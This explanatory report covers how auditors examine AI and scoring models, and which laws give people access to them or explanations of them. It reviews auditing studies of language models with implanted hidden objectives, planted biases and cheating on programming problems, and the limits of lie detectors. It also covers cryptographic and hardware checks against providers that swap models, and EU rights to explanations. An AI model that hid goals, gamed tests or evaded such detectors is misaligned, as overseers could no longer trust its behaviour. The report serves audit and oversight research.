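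Internal tools did sometimes help. One of the document-trained models was sceptical of AI regulation, and the auditor noticed this in only 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat. With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor saw features related to regulation and criticism of government, asked about them, and succeeded in 8 runs. It succeeded in 15 with each of two questioning tools. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and no internal tool helped reveal this. But when the auditor had the model write the user's messages, the model invented users who worked at Anthropic, so the auditor knew what to test.

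These scores depend on the auditor as well as the tools. In a model trained to cheat on programming problems, the autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats of programming competitions. The auditor saw them and still asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable auditor might learn more from the same evidence.

### Implanted and natural behaviours

Researchers implant behaviours in models so that they know the right answer, but an implanted behaviour may be easier to find with internal methods than a natural one. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to give small language models harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk showed up about equally often with every method. Internal methods still found the quirk far more easily in some models than in others. The quirk was often harder to find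 when it came from data mixed into a normal stage of training, which is probably closer to how real faults arise.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) studied behaviours that nobody had implanted. In one case, Google's Gemma model misread a short piece of code and stated the wrong range in 26 of 30 replies. The code named two parameters "max" and "min", although they didn't work as a maximum and minimum. After the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 replies. The researchers collected many such cases and asked another language model to predict whether a given edit would change Gemma's behaviour. This second model could read the conversation, and in some versions of the test it could also use one of three tools that read Gemma's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions.

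The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but it described the feature as the cause of the behaviour in only 0.6% of the cases where the edit mattered. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools do better on implanted behaviours because an implanted secret can show up in the activations as a subject that appears nowhere in the prompt, while the cause of a natural mistake is usually something in the prompt and so doesn't stand out.

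Their test favours queries, because they only included behaviours whose causes could be found by editing the prompt. They acknowledge that internal tools matter most when no such experiment exists. But a full investigation by queries cost only $1 to $2 per behaviour, so an auditor who can run such an experiment has little reason to start by examining the activations.

Questioning is also limited by how much a model reveals. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports an audit of 163 clinical language models with planted biases. The more often a model stated its bias, the more successful an auditor was at finding it by questioning, with a correlation of 0.79. A model that acts on a bias but never mentions it would be harder to catch this way.

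### Access, queries and computing power compared

The games compare whole packages of tools and permissions. Goyal and colleagues instead separately varied access to the model's internals, the number of queries, and computing power. For each of three auditing tasks, they trained a small neural network to do the audit. They first gave this network only the model's final output, then added the raw score behind it, then the hidden layers one at a time, from the one nearest the output to the one nearest the input. They measured computing power by the size of the auditing network, and ran every combination 64 times.

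The first task was to estimate a fairness gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, with gaps of different sizes, and the auditing network had between 4 and 100 queries for each estimate. The second task was to catch a provider that answers a query with the model's response to a different input. They built 1,500 similar classifiers and chose the substitute input to be as close as possible to the real one while producing the opposite decision with similar confidence. The third task was to detect whether a reply from one of four large language models was a lie. The models had answered true-or-false questions under instructions to be honest or to deceive, and the detector couldn't see the instructions.

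| Task | More access | More queries | Larger auditing network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap | Error falls by 1 to 3 percentage points | Error falls by 4 to 10 points, if the auditing network is large enough | Error falls by 2 to 10 points |
| Substituted answers | AUROC rises from 0.50 by 0.08 with raw scores, 0.06 with the last hidden layer and 0.05 with the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps |
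| Lies | AUROC rises by 0.13 with the last hidden layer, and by 0.01 or less with each further layer | AUROC rises by 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | AUROC rises by 0.035 at most |

Access does little to improve an estimate of the fairness gap, because the gap depends only on the model's outputs and the main difficulty is getting enough of them. Pitsiorlas and colleagues found that logits saved many more queries in their sequential tests, but they measured a gap in the logits themselves, while Goyal and colleagues always estimated the gap in predictions.

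Predictions alone were no better than chance at detecting substituted answers, with an AUROC of about 0.50 however many queries the auditor sent and however large its network was. A yes or no doesn't reveal which application produced it. The hidden layer nearest the input is more revealing, probably because it retains details of the input that later layers discard. Even so, the average gains bring the AUROC to only about 0.69. The experiment also assumes that a dishonest provider passes on the activations from the substitute input unaltered. A provider could try to forge them, although Goyal and colleagues expect many layers of activations to be harder to fake than a single decision.

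In lie detection, more data could partly make up for less access, and vice versa. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with only 100 transcripts and the last hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and that layer. A provider could therefore share a single layer, keep the rest of its model secret, and still give the auditor most of the benefit. How much access helped varied by model. From the text alone, the detector scored 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, the only model where deeper layers kept improving detection.

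These scores apply to the kind of lie that Goyal and colleagues trained the detectors on. They also tested the detectors on three other kinds: denying knowledge of the answer to a harmful question, choosing a different answer under pressure, and contradicting an earlier self-description. With full access and the most training data, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 on the original kind of lie to 0.67 on the new kinds. For answers changed under pressure, the detectors for Llama and Mistral did no better than chance. More training data often made results on the new kinds slightly worse, and more access also worsened results for some of them.

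Goyal and colleagues suggest that the detectors had partly learned to recognise an instruction to lie, which fits the failures that von Klinski and colleagues found. Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better results on lies about hidden goals after training on 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Variety in the training data probably helps, but an auditor can't be sure that a new lie will resemble any of the training examples.

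### Clinical models and GPT-6 Astra

Language models can also run the queries. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audit models that predict what happens to patients after a stroke. They trained eight models on data from a large clinical trial, using 25 facts about each patient, and made three copies of each model, each copy with one planted flaw. Some copies predicted too low a risk for a subgroup of patients. Others reversed the effect of a known risk factor or made the predicted risk jump suddenly at an arbitrary value, such as a particular blood pressure.

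Most of the flaws were large. The subgroup flaw lowered a patient's log-odds by 1, which would turn a predicted risk of 50% into 27%. Astra did not know which models had flaws, and could only run calculations and see the models' predictions. It audited each model three times, and the three runs always agreed. It found the planted flaw in 23 of the 24 flawed models (69 of 72 runs), missing only the smallest of the reversed risk factors.

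A script that Liu and Yang had written for the purpose found all 24. They knew which three kinds of flaw to look for and gave the script a list of established risk factors. Astra had to devise its own search and supply its own medical knowledge, but its instructions also named the three kinds of flaw, so the study doesn't show how well Astra would find an unexpected kind.

Astra also reported many other problems. Liu and Yang could check 1,089 of its reports against the models, and 60% of those failed the check. Most of the failures described something real but smaller than the threshold Liu and Yang had set beforehand, often a tiny step in a model built from decision trees. But 15% of the checkable reports described something they couldn't find in the model. Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of the 24 runs on models with no planted flaw. When Astra reported a planted flaw, it usually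 listed that flaw first, which makes the long lists easier to use, but someone still has to check each item with further queries.

Liu and Yang repeated the audit of the two unaltered neural networks with the weights available. Astra had to write a surrogate formula, which they scored by R², where 1 is a perfect match. The formula scored 0.951 with the weights and 0.947 without them. Neither network had a planted flaw, so this comparison covers only how well Astra described the networks.

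A related experiment did test whether access to a model's weights helps an auditor find a fault. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, simulated patients with bleeding around the brain and trained a network on records that left out some deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. The network therefore underestimated this group's risk of death. Astra found the group in all three runs with the weights and all three with queries alone.

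The experiment also shows that access to a network's weights can be less useful than it sounds. When Astra had to read the weights without running any calculations, it recovered every planted relationship in networks with 353 weights. With 3,457 weights, it found one type of relationship in only one of three attempts. Once it could run calculations, it succeeded every time on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and it did equally well without seeing the weights. Astra did need the weights to repair the network, which can't be done with queries, but it did worst at that task.

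### The question and the size of the model

These results are consistent if the value of access depends on what an audit is looking for. Goyal and colleagues tested for fairness gaps and substituted answers using classifiers of the same design, each with fewer than 900 weights. Access hardly mattered for finding fairness gaps but was essential for finding substituted answers, so model size can't explain the difference. A fairness gap is a property of the outputs, but whether an output belongs to the input the auditor sent depends on how the provider produced it, which a yes-or-no answer doesn't show. A lie is similar, because it depends on what the model represents as true as well as on what it writes.

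Liu and Yang's planted flaws were also facts about outputs, since each changed the predictions for some patients. Here the size of the model does matter, because it affects how hard a flaw is to find. The stroke models take 21 yes-or-no facts and four other numbers. A computer could quickly run through the yes-or-no facts' 2.1 million or so combinations, and the relationships between inputs and predictions are mostly simple. Even a ten-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10⁴⁰ possibilities. If a language model shows a behaviour in only a few of them, queries may never trigger it, even though it is still a fact about the model's outputs.

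Looking inside should therefore help most with large models, yet questioning worked better in AuditBench. One reason is that the implanted behaviours did appear in conversation if the auditor raised the right subject, and the better questioning tools made the model reveal that subject. Another is that current tools for reading activations return long, noisy output that the auditor often couldn't use. Better tools could change this result, and it doesn't apply to questions like the one about the two identical denials, where the transcript can't contain the answer.

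The game that Marks and colleagues ran is harder to interpret, because its winners could search the training data as well as the model. If they found the objective through the data, the result supports outside-the-box access and is little evidence about whether reading activations helps. To find out, somebody would have to give one team the weights and another the training data. Goyal and colleagues list both kinds of access among the things they have yet to test.

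## How can an auditor know that the model examined is the model in use?

An auditor's findings apply only to the version of the network that the lender supplied, whether the auditor queries it or reads its activations. The lender may be running a different version, or may replace the audited one a month later. A dishonest provider might also give an auditor different answers from those it gives its customers.

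Facebook's algorithm changed without notice during a 2020 study of polarisation on the platform, according to *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026). Companies that sell access to language models also have a financial motive to switch models. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion weights and serves one with 8 billion. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that if a provider does this for only some requests, nobody can tell from any single response.

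### Commitments

A lender makes a cryptographic commitment to a model by feeding the model's weights and a long random number into a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string, and publishing the string. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the lender cannot find different weights that produce the same one. Without the random number, an outsider could discover the weights of a simple scorecard by trying plausible values, such as 5 points per €1,000 of debt, until the string matched.

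The commitment should cover everything that affects the decision. Suppose the lender commits only to the weights, passes the audit and then raises the cut-off from 500 points to 520. The weights still match the commitment, but fewer people get loans. The commitment should also cover the list of high-default postcodes, because the lender could change that after the audit too.

The lender should commit to a model before the auditor draws the test cases. Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* that a model can pass an audit on test data its provider already knew and fail on fresh data.

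*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) applied these ideas to the oversight of automated decisions about loans, visas and tax audits. Kroll's abstract in Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms* describes a protocol in which an organisation commits to its decision policy and later proves that it followed the policy, even if some or all of the policy stays secret.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

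To show that it used the committed model, the lender could open the envelope, but then everyone would see the weights. A zero-knowledge proof avoids this. It convinces a checker that a statement about secret information is true and reveals nothing else. For the applicant with 490 points, the statement would be:

the lender knows a model m and a random number r such that commit(m, r) = C, and m gives this application 490 points

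Here C is the published string. The lender's software writes the whole calculation as a long list of equations, which the checker tests with random numbers. The lender's replies must fit all the equations at once, which is extremely unlikely if even one equation is false. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, puts the chance at about one in 10³¹ for one recent system. In practice the software derives the random numbers from a hash, so the lender can send the proof as a file.

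For the lender, the full procedure would run like this:

1. The lender publishes C.
2. The auditor draws test applications and sends them.
3. The lender returns its decisions, with a proof that the model in C produced them.
4. If the results meet the standard, the auditor signs C.
5. The lender sends every later applicant a decision and a proof that refers to C. Software on the applicant's phone, or at a consumer group, checks the proof and the auditor's signature.

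A lender that switches models can no longer produce valid proofs for C. But a valid proof doesn't show that the inputs are correct. If the lender's file on an applicant includes the debts of someone else with the same name, the applicant will still receive a valid proof of a score based on those debts.

### Proofs of fairness and of explanations

The lender can also prove the size of its fairness gap without showing the auditor the model or the applicants' records. Uddin, Orpita and colleagues (2026) did this in *ZK-SR117* with a model much like the lender's, which predicts mortgage approvals from income, loan amount and two debt ratios. In their design, a bank examiner publishes a number that determines which records the bank must use, so the bank can't pick favourable ones. The proved gap between white and non-white applicants was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 6.5 in the full set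 of 102,477 test records.

The bank could still filter its records before it receives the examiner's number. Uddin and colleagues would prevent this by requiring the bank to commit to the records when it files them with regulators, but they haven't built that step. They also ran into a data error. One application's loan-to-value ratio, probably a code for missing information, was so extreme that the proof containing it did not finish within five minutes. After they capped extreme values, the gap in the test records fell from 9.1 to 6.5 points. They attribute the drop to that record, but the cap applied to every record, so others may have contributed. If the proof had finished without the cap, it would have been valid even though the gap was misleading.

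*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) proves a different property. It gives each applicant a certificate with a distance ε. Everyone whose ordinary features are within ε of the applicant's gets the same decision, whatever their sensitive features, such as gender. This would tell the lender's auditor very little, because place of birth is not an input to the lender's network and ε would only measure how far the applicant is from the cut-off. The 15-point gap could remain even if every applicant had a valid certificate.

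In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) use no test records, partly because a proof about one dataset may not hold for other people. They calculate an upper limit on the gap from the network's weights and summary statistics about the population. This method scales to much bigger networks, but the limit is very loose. No gap can exceed 1, yet the limit was 57.0 for a network with a gap of 0.095 and 54.8 for another with a gap of 0.007. Zhang and colleagues consider the limit a good indication of fairness among networks of the same design, and suggest adjusting it for size to compare different designs. However, these two networks had the same design, and a regulator could hardly have told them apart by their limits.

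*ExpProof* applies zero-knowledge proofs to LIME. The lender commits to its network beforehand, and the lender and the applicant each contribute a random number, so neither controls which variations of the application LIME generates. This limits the lender's ability to pick a convenient explanation after seeing the case. However, LIME can describe the network badly even when it is run correctly.

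The table shows how long the proofs took.

| Source | Model | What the proof shows | Time to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | Logistic regression, 4 features | Group counts that give the fairness gap on 32,768 records | About 4 seconds for each of 32 proofs |
| Yadav and colleagues | Networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 8 units | A safe value of ε for one applicant | About 1.2 minutes on German Credit |
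| *ExpProof* | Networks with two layers of 16 units | The provider ran LIME as agreed | Up to 1.5 minutes |
| Zhang and colleagues | Network with 47 million weights | An upper limit on the fairness gap | 343 seconds |
| Solberg | Language model with about 32 billion weights | The model produced this text | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens |

Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. A customer can check an explanation from *ExpProof* in about 0.12 seconds. Because checking is so easy, people may take a passed check as proof of more than it covers. In *Don't Trust the Process*, Paris, Moon and Guo (2026) argue that dishonest providers can exploit loopholes in technical verification to gain trust they don't deserve.

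### Proofs for language models

Proofs for large language models have become practical only recently. According to *NanoZK* (2026), an earlier system, ZKML, needed 67 minutes to produce one proof for a model the size of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In April, *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) still judged the technique not yet ready for language models that assess grant applications. By November, Solberg could prove a request of 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words) for 6.4 cents on a single graphics processor. Proving still takes 41 to 50 times as long as the model's own computation.

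Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights, so the system suits models whose weights are already public. Solberg also describes Anthropic's FlashProve, which hides the weights and works on a model with 400 billion of them. By default, each of FlashProve's proofs checks only one token.

Both systems replace the original model with a version that calculates in whole numbers, because ordinary computer arithmetic gives slightly different results on different machines. Solberg's version picks the same next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. An auditor who tested the original has therefore not tested the model the proofs are about.

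### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an encrypted area of memory that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip calculates a hash of the program and signs it with a key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can then check which program ran.

In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues built an audit that runs in a protected program on Amazon's servers. The provider uploads its model and the auditor uploads the test questions, both encrypted, so neither party sees what the other uploaded. The protected program runs the tests and publishes a signed record that ties the result to hashes of the model and the tests. When a customer uses the model later, the program stops if the model's hash doesn't match the record.

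The prototype ran Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small language model, and produced 1.8 tokens a second, compared with 202 on a graphics processor. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $2.61 on the same kind of processor without the protection and $0.12 on the graphics processor. The protected audit therefore cost about 48 times as much as running the model on the graphics processor. Schnabl and colleagues report a 21.7-fold overhead, which matches the price without the protection. They expect protected graphics processors to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

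The researchers also had to compress the model because memory was limited. The compressed version answered 51.4% of a set of exam questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the original, partly because of the compression. Under their protocol, a provider can prove that it made the compressed version from the original, then deploy the original based on the compressed version's audit. The signed record would be accurate, but the auditor would still need evidence that the two versions behave alike.

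The guarantee holds only if the chip is secure. Uddin and colleagues mention two past attacks on Intel's protected memory, Foreshadow and Plundervolt. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on chips from several manufacturers, which makes a result harder to fake but means that a single compromised chip can leak the model. Someone must also keep the list of approved hashes, and *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* warns that a public agency has a conflict of interest if it keeps the list for its own system.

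### Replaying logged decisions

Replay needs neither proofs nor special chips, though the auditor must be able to run the audited model. The lender logs every live application with its score and publishes a commitment to each day's log. The auditor later picks entries at random, runs them through the audited model and compares the scores. If a different model changed the scores of a share ρ of applicants, the chance that k checks find at least one of them is:

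1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

If the examined model and the model in use give different results for 1% of cases, an auditor needs to check 299 randomly chosen cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one difference. Comparing scores instead of decisions helps, because two models may score an applicant differently and still both approve the loan.

Replay fails if the lender leaves decisions out of the log, so applicants need a way to check that theirs are included. In *OATH* (2024), the provider answers customers much as usual and later uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that a sample of the answers came from the right model. Zhang and colleagues report that sampling reduces the number of proofs from one million to 7,600. They also cite an estimate of 115 days for a network with 42.5 million weights.

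Language models are harder to replay because the same request can produce different text each time. Some of the variation comes from random choices and some from tiny rounding differences. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) have the provider and a trusted copy of the model use the same random seed, so that both make the same random choices. The auditor then checks for more mismatches than rounding can explain. When the provider won't share a seed, *API-TAIL* uses only the returned text to measure how unlikely each response would be from the advertised model. A legitimate change of settings shifts this measure for all the responses together, whereas a substitute model produces individual responses that remain unlikely under any setting.

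An auditor can also spot-check the calculation behind a single answer. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the provider commits to every intermediate value and then reveals a few randomly chosen paths through the network. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM, a full zero-knowledge system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of Llama-2-7B. But each check reveals some of the weights and could miss a small deviation.

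### Audits that lapse

Retraining the lender's network changes its hash, so the audit no longer covers the model in use. Uddin and colleagues tested this by retraining their model, and the checking software for the new version rejected the old version's proof. But a new hash doesn't show whether the change matters, because even altering the last decimal of one weight produces one.

Repeating the full audit is the safest response, but a lender that retrains every month would need 6,800 queries each time just to test for an 8-point gap. The auditor could instead run the new model on the same applicants as before. If the old and new models disagree on a share d₁ of one group and d₂ of the other, then:

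new gap ≤ old gap + d₁ + d₂

If the old gap was 2 points and the old and new models disagree on 1% of each group, the new gap on those applicants is at most 4 points, which is within a 5-point tolerance. The auditor should leave some margin, because all these figures come from a sample. *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) develops a related idea, in which the auditor identifies the updates that would preserve the audited property. *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating* (2026) warns that a method for comparing versions can give more definite verdicts but also more wrong ones.

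An audit can go out of date even if nobody changes the model, because the fairness gap depends on who applies. If a new advertising campaign attracts lower-earning applicants born abroad, the lender's gap may widen even though every proof remains valid. The auditor can detect this from the log of live decisions, without querying the model, if someone has recorded where the applicants were born.

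## When is access needed, when an explanation, and when both?

Whether someone needs access to a model, an explanation of it, or both depends on what they have to do. A regulator who suspects a lender of discrimination has a different task from an applicant who wants to know why the lender refused them, even though both are asking about the same model. A judge, a doctor or caseworker looking at a single score, and an engineer fixing a fault also have different tasks.

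### The regulator

A regulator has to find out whether a model meets a standard across everyone it scores. Even accurate refusal letters can't show this, because they leave out everyone the lender approved. To measure the lender's fairness gap, the regulator needs to query the model or see a log of live decisions. It also needs the applicants' places of birth and some assurance that the model it tests is the one in use. To find the cause, it may also need the training data and documents, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-risk score.

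Access won't settle everything, though. If postcodes turn out to widen the gap, the regulator has to ask why the lender uses them, which only the lender's staff can answer. It also has to ask whether something less harmful would predict default equally well, and tests can help with that.

### The person with the score

An applicant who just wants a loan next time needs advice that works, such as "pay off €2,000 of debt". They don't need access to the model if the lender promises to honour the advice.

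An applicant who thinks the refusal was wrong needs to see what information the lender held and know which parts of it affected the decision. Ideally, they could also try a few corrected versions, which is the "what-if" access that Freiesleben and colleagues propose. If they suspect that the explanation is false, someone with deeper access has to check it for them.

Teachers in Houston, Texas, were in this position. Their school district paid the software company SAS to estimate how much each teacher had added to pupils' test results, and used low scores as grounds for ending contracts. SAS kept its method secret, and the district did not verify the scores. The teachers' union sued. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal judge let the union proceed with its claim that the district had denied teachers a fair procedure.

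The judge accepted that anything from a typing error to a bug in the code could produce a wrong score, and that a teacher had no meaningful way to find out. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores, despite seeing far more of the code than any teacher could. The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which would be expensive and might change everyone else's scores.

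The teachers could read general descriptions of the method, but they couldn't check the arithmetic in their own case and had nobody independent who could check it for them. The judge didn't order SAS to publish its secrets. He reasoned that if a public body's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to strike down the policy and leave the secret intact. The case was settled later that year without a trial, and the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores that nobody could verify.

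The ruling is narrow. The court rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims, and the surviving claim depended on their rights against a public employer. Someone turned down by a private lender could not make the same argument.

### The court, the clinician and the developer

A court needs both access and explanation, but an independent expert can operate the model for the judge and explain the results. The evidence also has to match the claim. The court needs a measured fairness gap to judge a claim of discrimination against a group, and an account of the decision to judge a dispute about one refusal.

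A clinician has a few minutes to decide whether to rely on one prediction. An explanation helps if it contains something the clinician can compare with the patient, such as a blood pressure reading that is obviously wrong. It helps much less with a fault in the model itself. One flaw Liu and Yang planted in their stroke models made the predicted risk far too low for a whole subgroup. A clinician who saw such a prediction with a list of plausible factors would have little reason to doubt it. A warning that the model underestimates risk for similar patients would be much more useful, but someone with access to the model has to do the testing first. The same applies to a caseworker looking at a fraud score.

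A developer who has to repair a model needs the most access: weights, code and training data. Explanations can still suggest where to look for the fault. Someone who builds a product on another company's model may find a fault by querying it, but only that company can repair it.

| Who | Job | Access | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Test compliance across a population | Queries or decision logs, with data on the groups; documents and training data to find causes | The provider's reasons for its design choices |
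| Applicant who will reapply | Get a different result | None, if the lender honours its advice | A change that is within reach and would reverse the decision |
| Applicant who contests | Show that a decision was wrong | Their own data and a few corrected queries; an authority or court checks the rest | Which data counted, and how they led to the result |
| Court | Weigh evidence | Through an independent expert | The expert's findings, in terms the judge can question |
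| Clinician or caseworker | Decide whether to rely on one output | None in person, but test results from someone who has it | Reasons to compare with the case at hand |
| Developer | Find and repair a fault | Weights, code and training data | Hints to test |

### A €10 phone contract

In the leading European case on explanations, an Austrian mobile operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, called CK in the court papers, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a bad risk. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The agency told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, which didn't explain how it had reached her score.

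The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose more. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets excused it, and lost in October 2019. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, still concluded that the agency had done enough, although the agency had told CK nothing new since the ruling.

CK then took the city to Vienna's administrative court, which asked an expert what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert said it had to provide something close to access: the personal data that went into the score, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

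The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the score the agency sent to CK showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The court thought the right would be useless if companies could give false information and nobody could verify it. It put its questions to the EU's Court of Justice, which answered on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22).

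### What the Court of Justice decided

The judges reasoned mainly from the information's purpose. The GDPR lets people contest a fully automated decision and give their view, and they can't do either properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. They therefore have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism worked and of the result it produced.

The explanation has to describe the procedure and principles the company actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of their data it used. It has to be concise, easy to find and in plain language. Complicated calculations don't excuse a company from this duty.

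A complex formula or a detailed description of every step fails this test because it isn't concise and intelligible enough. The CJEU drew on guidance from the EU's data protection authorities, who tell companies to find simple ways to give the reasons or criteria behind a decision, but don't necessarily require them to disclose the full algorithm. The authorities also recommend using real, tangible examples to describe what a decision may mean for someone.

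For credit scores, the judges suggested that the Vienna court might find it enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed her result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation. But they left the assessment to that court, so not every counterfactual will necessarily be enough.

Under the ruling, the lender cannot send a refused applicant thousands of network weights. Because the objection was to complexity, a lender whose whole model is a simple scorecard with four terms could probably print the sum with a sentence or two of explanation. If the applicant must be able to understand which of their data the lender used, it seems the letter has to mention their postcode as well as their debts.

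The judges dealt separately with the conflict between CK's two scores. Her general right to see her own data let her obtain the credit profile behind the refusal and check that her data were correct. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at the real score and why this differed from the one it had sent her.

The CJEU ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's personal data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person gets to see. Austria had a law that, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU held that a country can't decide the outcome in advance like this, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

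CK did not win everything her expert had proposed, and she has no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores. She gets an explanation, and where secrecy is in dispute, somebody who can keep the secret gets access. This division fits the table well, since few people in CK's position could do much with the formula. But the process was slow, as the ruling came more than five years after she first won, and the case then had to go back to Vienna.

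### Decisions that a person signs

The right that CK used covers decisions based solely on automated processing. A lender might try to avoid it by having an employee approve each refusal, or by buying its scores from an agency that makes no lending decisions. An earlier judgment about the credit bureau SCHUFA prevents the second. According to the law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the Court held in 2023 that the score itself counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

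The AI Act goes further where a person makes the final decision. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected believes it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. A loan applicant could therefore ask how the loan officer used the score, which an explanation of the model alone would leave out.

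Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Since C-203/22 gives people a fairly strong right to an explanation of fully automated decisions, Article 86 probably adds most for decisions with a human in the loop. AlgoSoc's *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024) welcomed Article 86 but questioned its practical impact.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act has had very little impact so far. It formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it depends on the rules for high-risk systems, which the European Union postponed in July 2026 through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus. The rules now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, hiring and welfare, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. The legislators said that technical standards and national authorities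 were not ready.

It is unclear whether anyone can rely on Article 86 before December 2027, and some people may have to wait longer. Under the amended transition rule, the Act applies to a high-risk system already in use on that date only if its design later changes significantly. On a plain reading, a lender that launches its network in November 2027 and leaves the design unchanged would not have to provide explanations under Article 86, although its GDPR duties would remain. It is also unclear whether monthly retraining counts as a significant change. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists a final deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

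France already goes further for public bodies. Under a 2016 law, a citizen can ask how much an algorithm contributed to an administrative decision, which data it used and where they came from, and what weights it applied to that person's situation. The right covers decisions an official makes with an algorithm's help. A full answer for a model like Rotterdam's, with 315 inputs, might be too long for most people to use, but a welfare recipient could at least look for the language variables.

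### What European authorities can inspect

The AI Act gives regulators access in stages. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 74* entitles the authorities that supervise high-risk systems to see the provider's documents and its training, validation and testing data, remotely where appropriate. They can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have either exhausted tests based on the data and documents or found those tests insufficient. For a lender, the authority would normally be its financial supervisor. EU product safety law also lets authorities obtain samples under a false identity, and Article 74 lets them do this remotely, which might allow a supervisor to send paired applications without identifying itself.

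This order makes sense for a fairness gap, which depends on a model's outputs, but it suits other questions less well. In the experiments by Goyal and colleagues, an auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions could not tell whether an answer belonged to the input they had sent. Article 74 doesn't mention weights or activations, so an authority that wanted them would have to argue that they count as documentation or fall under its general powers.

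For general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, the law is much more explicit. The European Commission's *Article 92* page sets out the Commission's power to evaluate these models when information from the provider is insufficient, or to investigate risks on a European scale. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, the Commission can demand access to the weights, the source code and the infrastructure that runs the model, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also require the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, so the provider can't learn which tests the Commission ran. When the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with AI companies over at least the previous 12 months.

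This power is legally stronger than the voluntary agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI have made with outside evaluators, because the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. But the power is only a few months old, and the right to inspect the weights doesn't guarantee that the Commission has staff who know how to analyze them.

The AI Omnibus also gave the Commission's AI Office a power that combines access and explanation. The Office now supervises most AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, along with AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. It can order a company to provide "access to, and explanations relating to" such a system, enter its premises, question staff and appoint independent auditors. A company risks a fine if it supplies misleading information, even unknowingly. Unlike a refused applicant, the AI Office therefore has a remedy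 against a false explanation.

Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must already assess the risks their services create and pay for an independent audit every year. They must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. Users get only a description of the main factors that determine what a recommender system shows them. The EU now treats the risk assessments and audits as the starting point for examining AI built into these services, but the AI Office can still investigate further.

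| Provision | What it grants | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | An explanation of a fully automated decision | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a decision based on a high-risk system | In force on paper; the high-risk rules it depends on start in December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 74 | Documents, data and, as a last resort, source code for authorities | In force, but the main requirements to check start in December 2027 or August 2028 |
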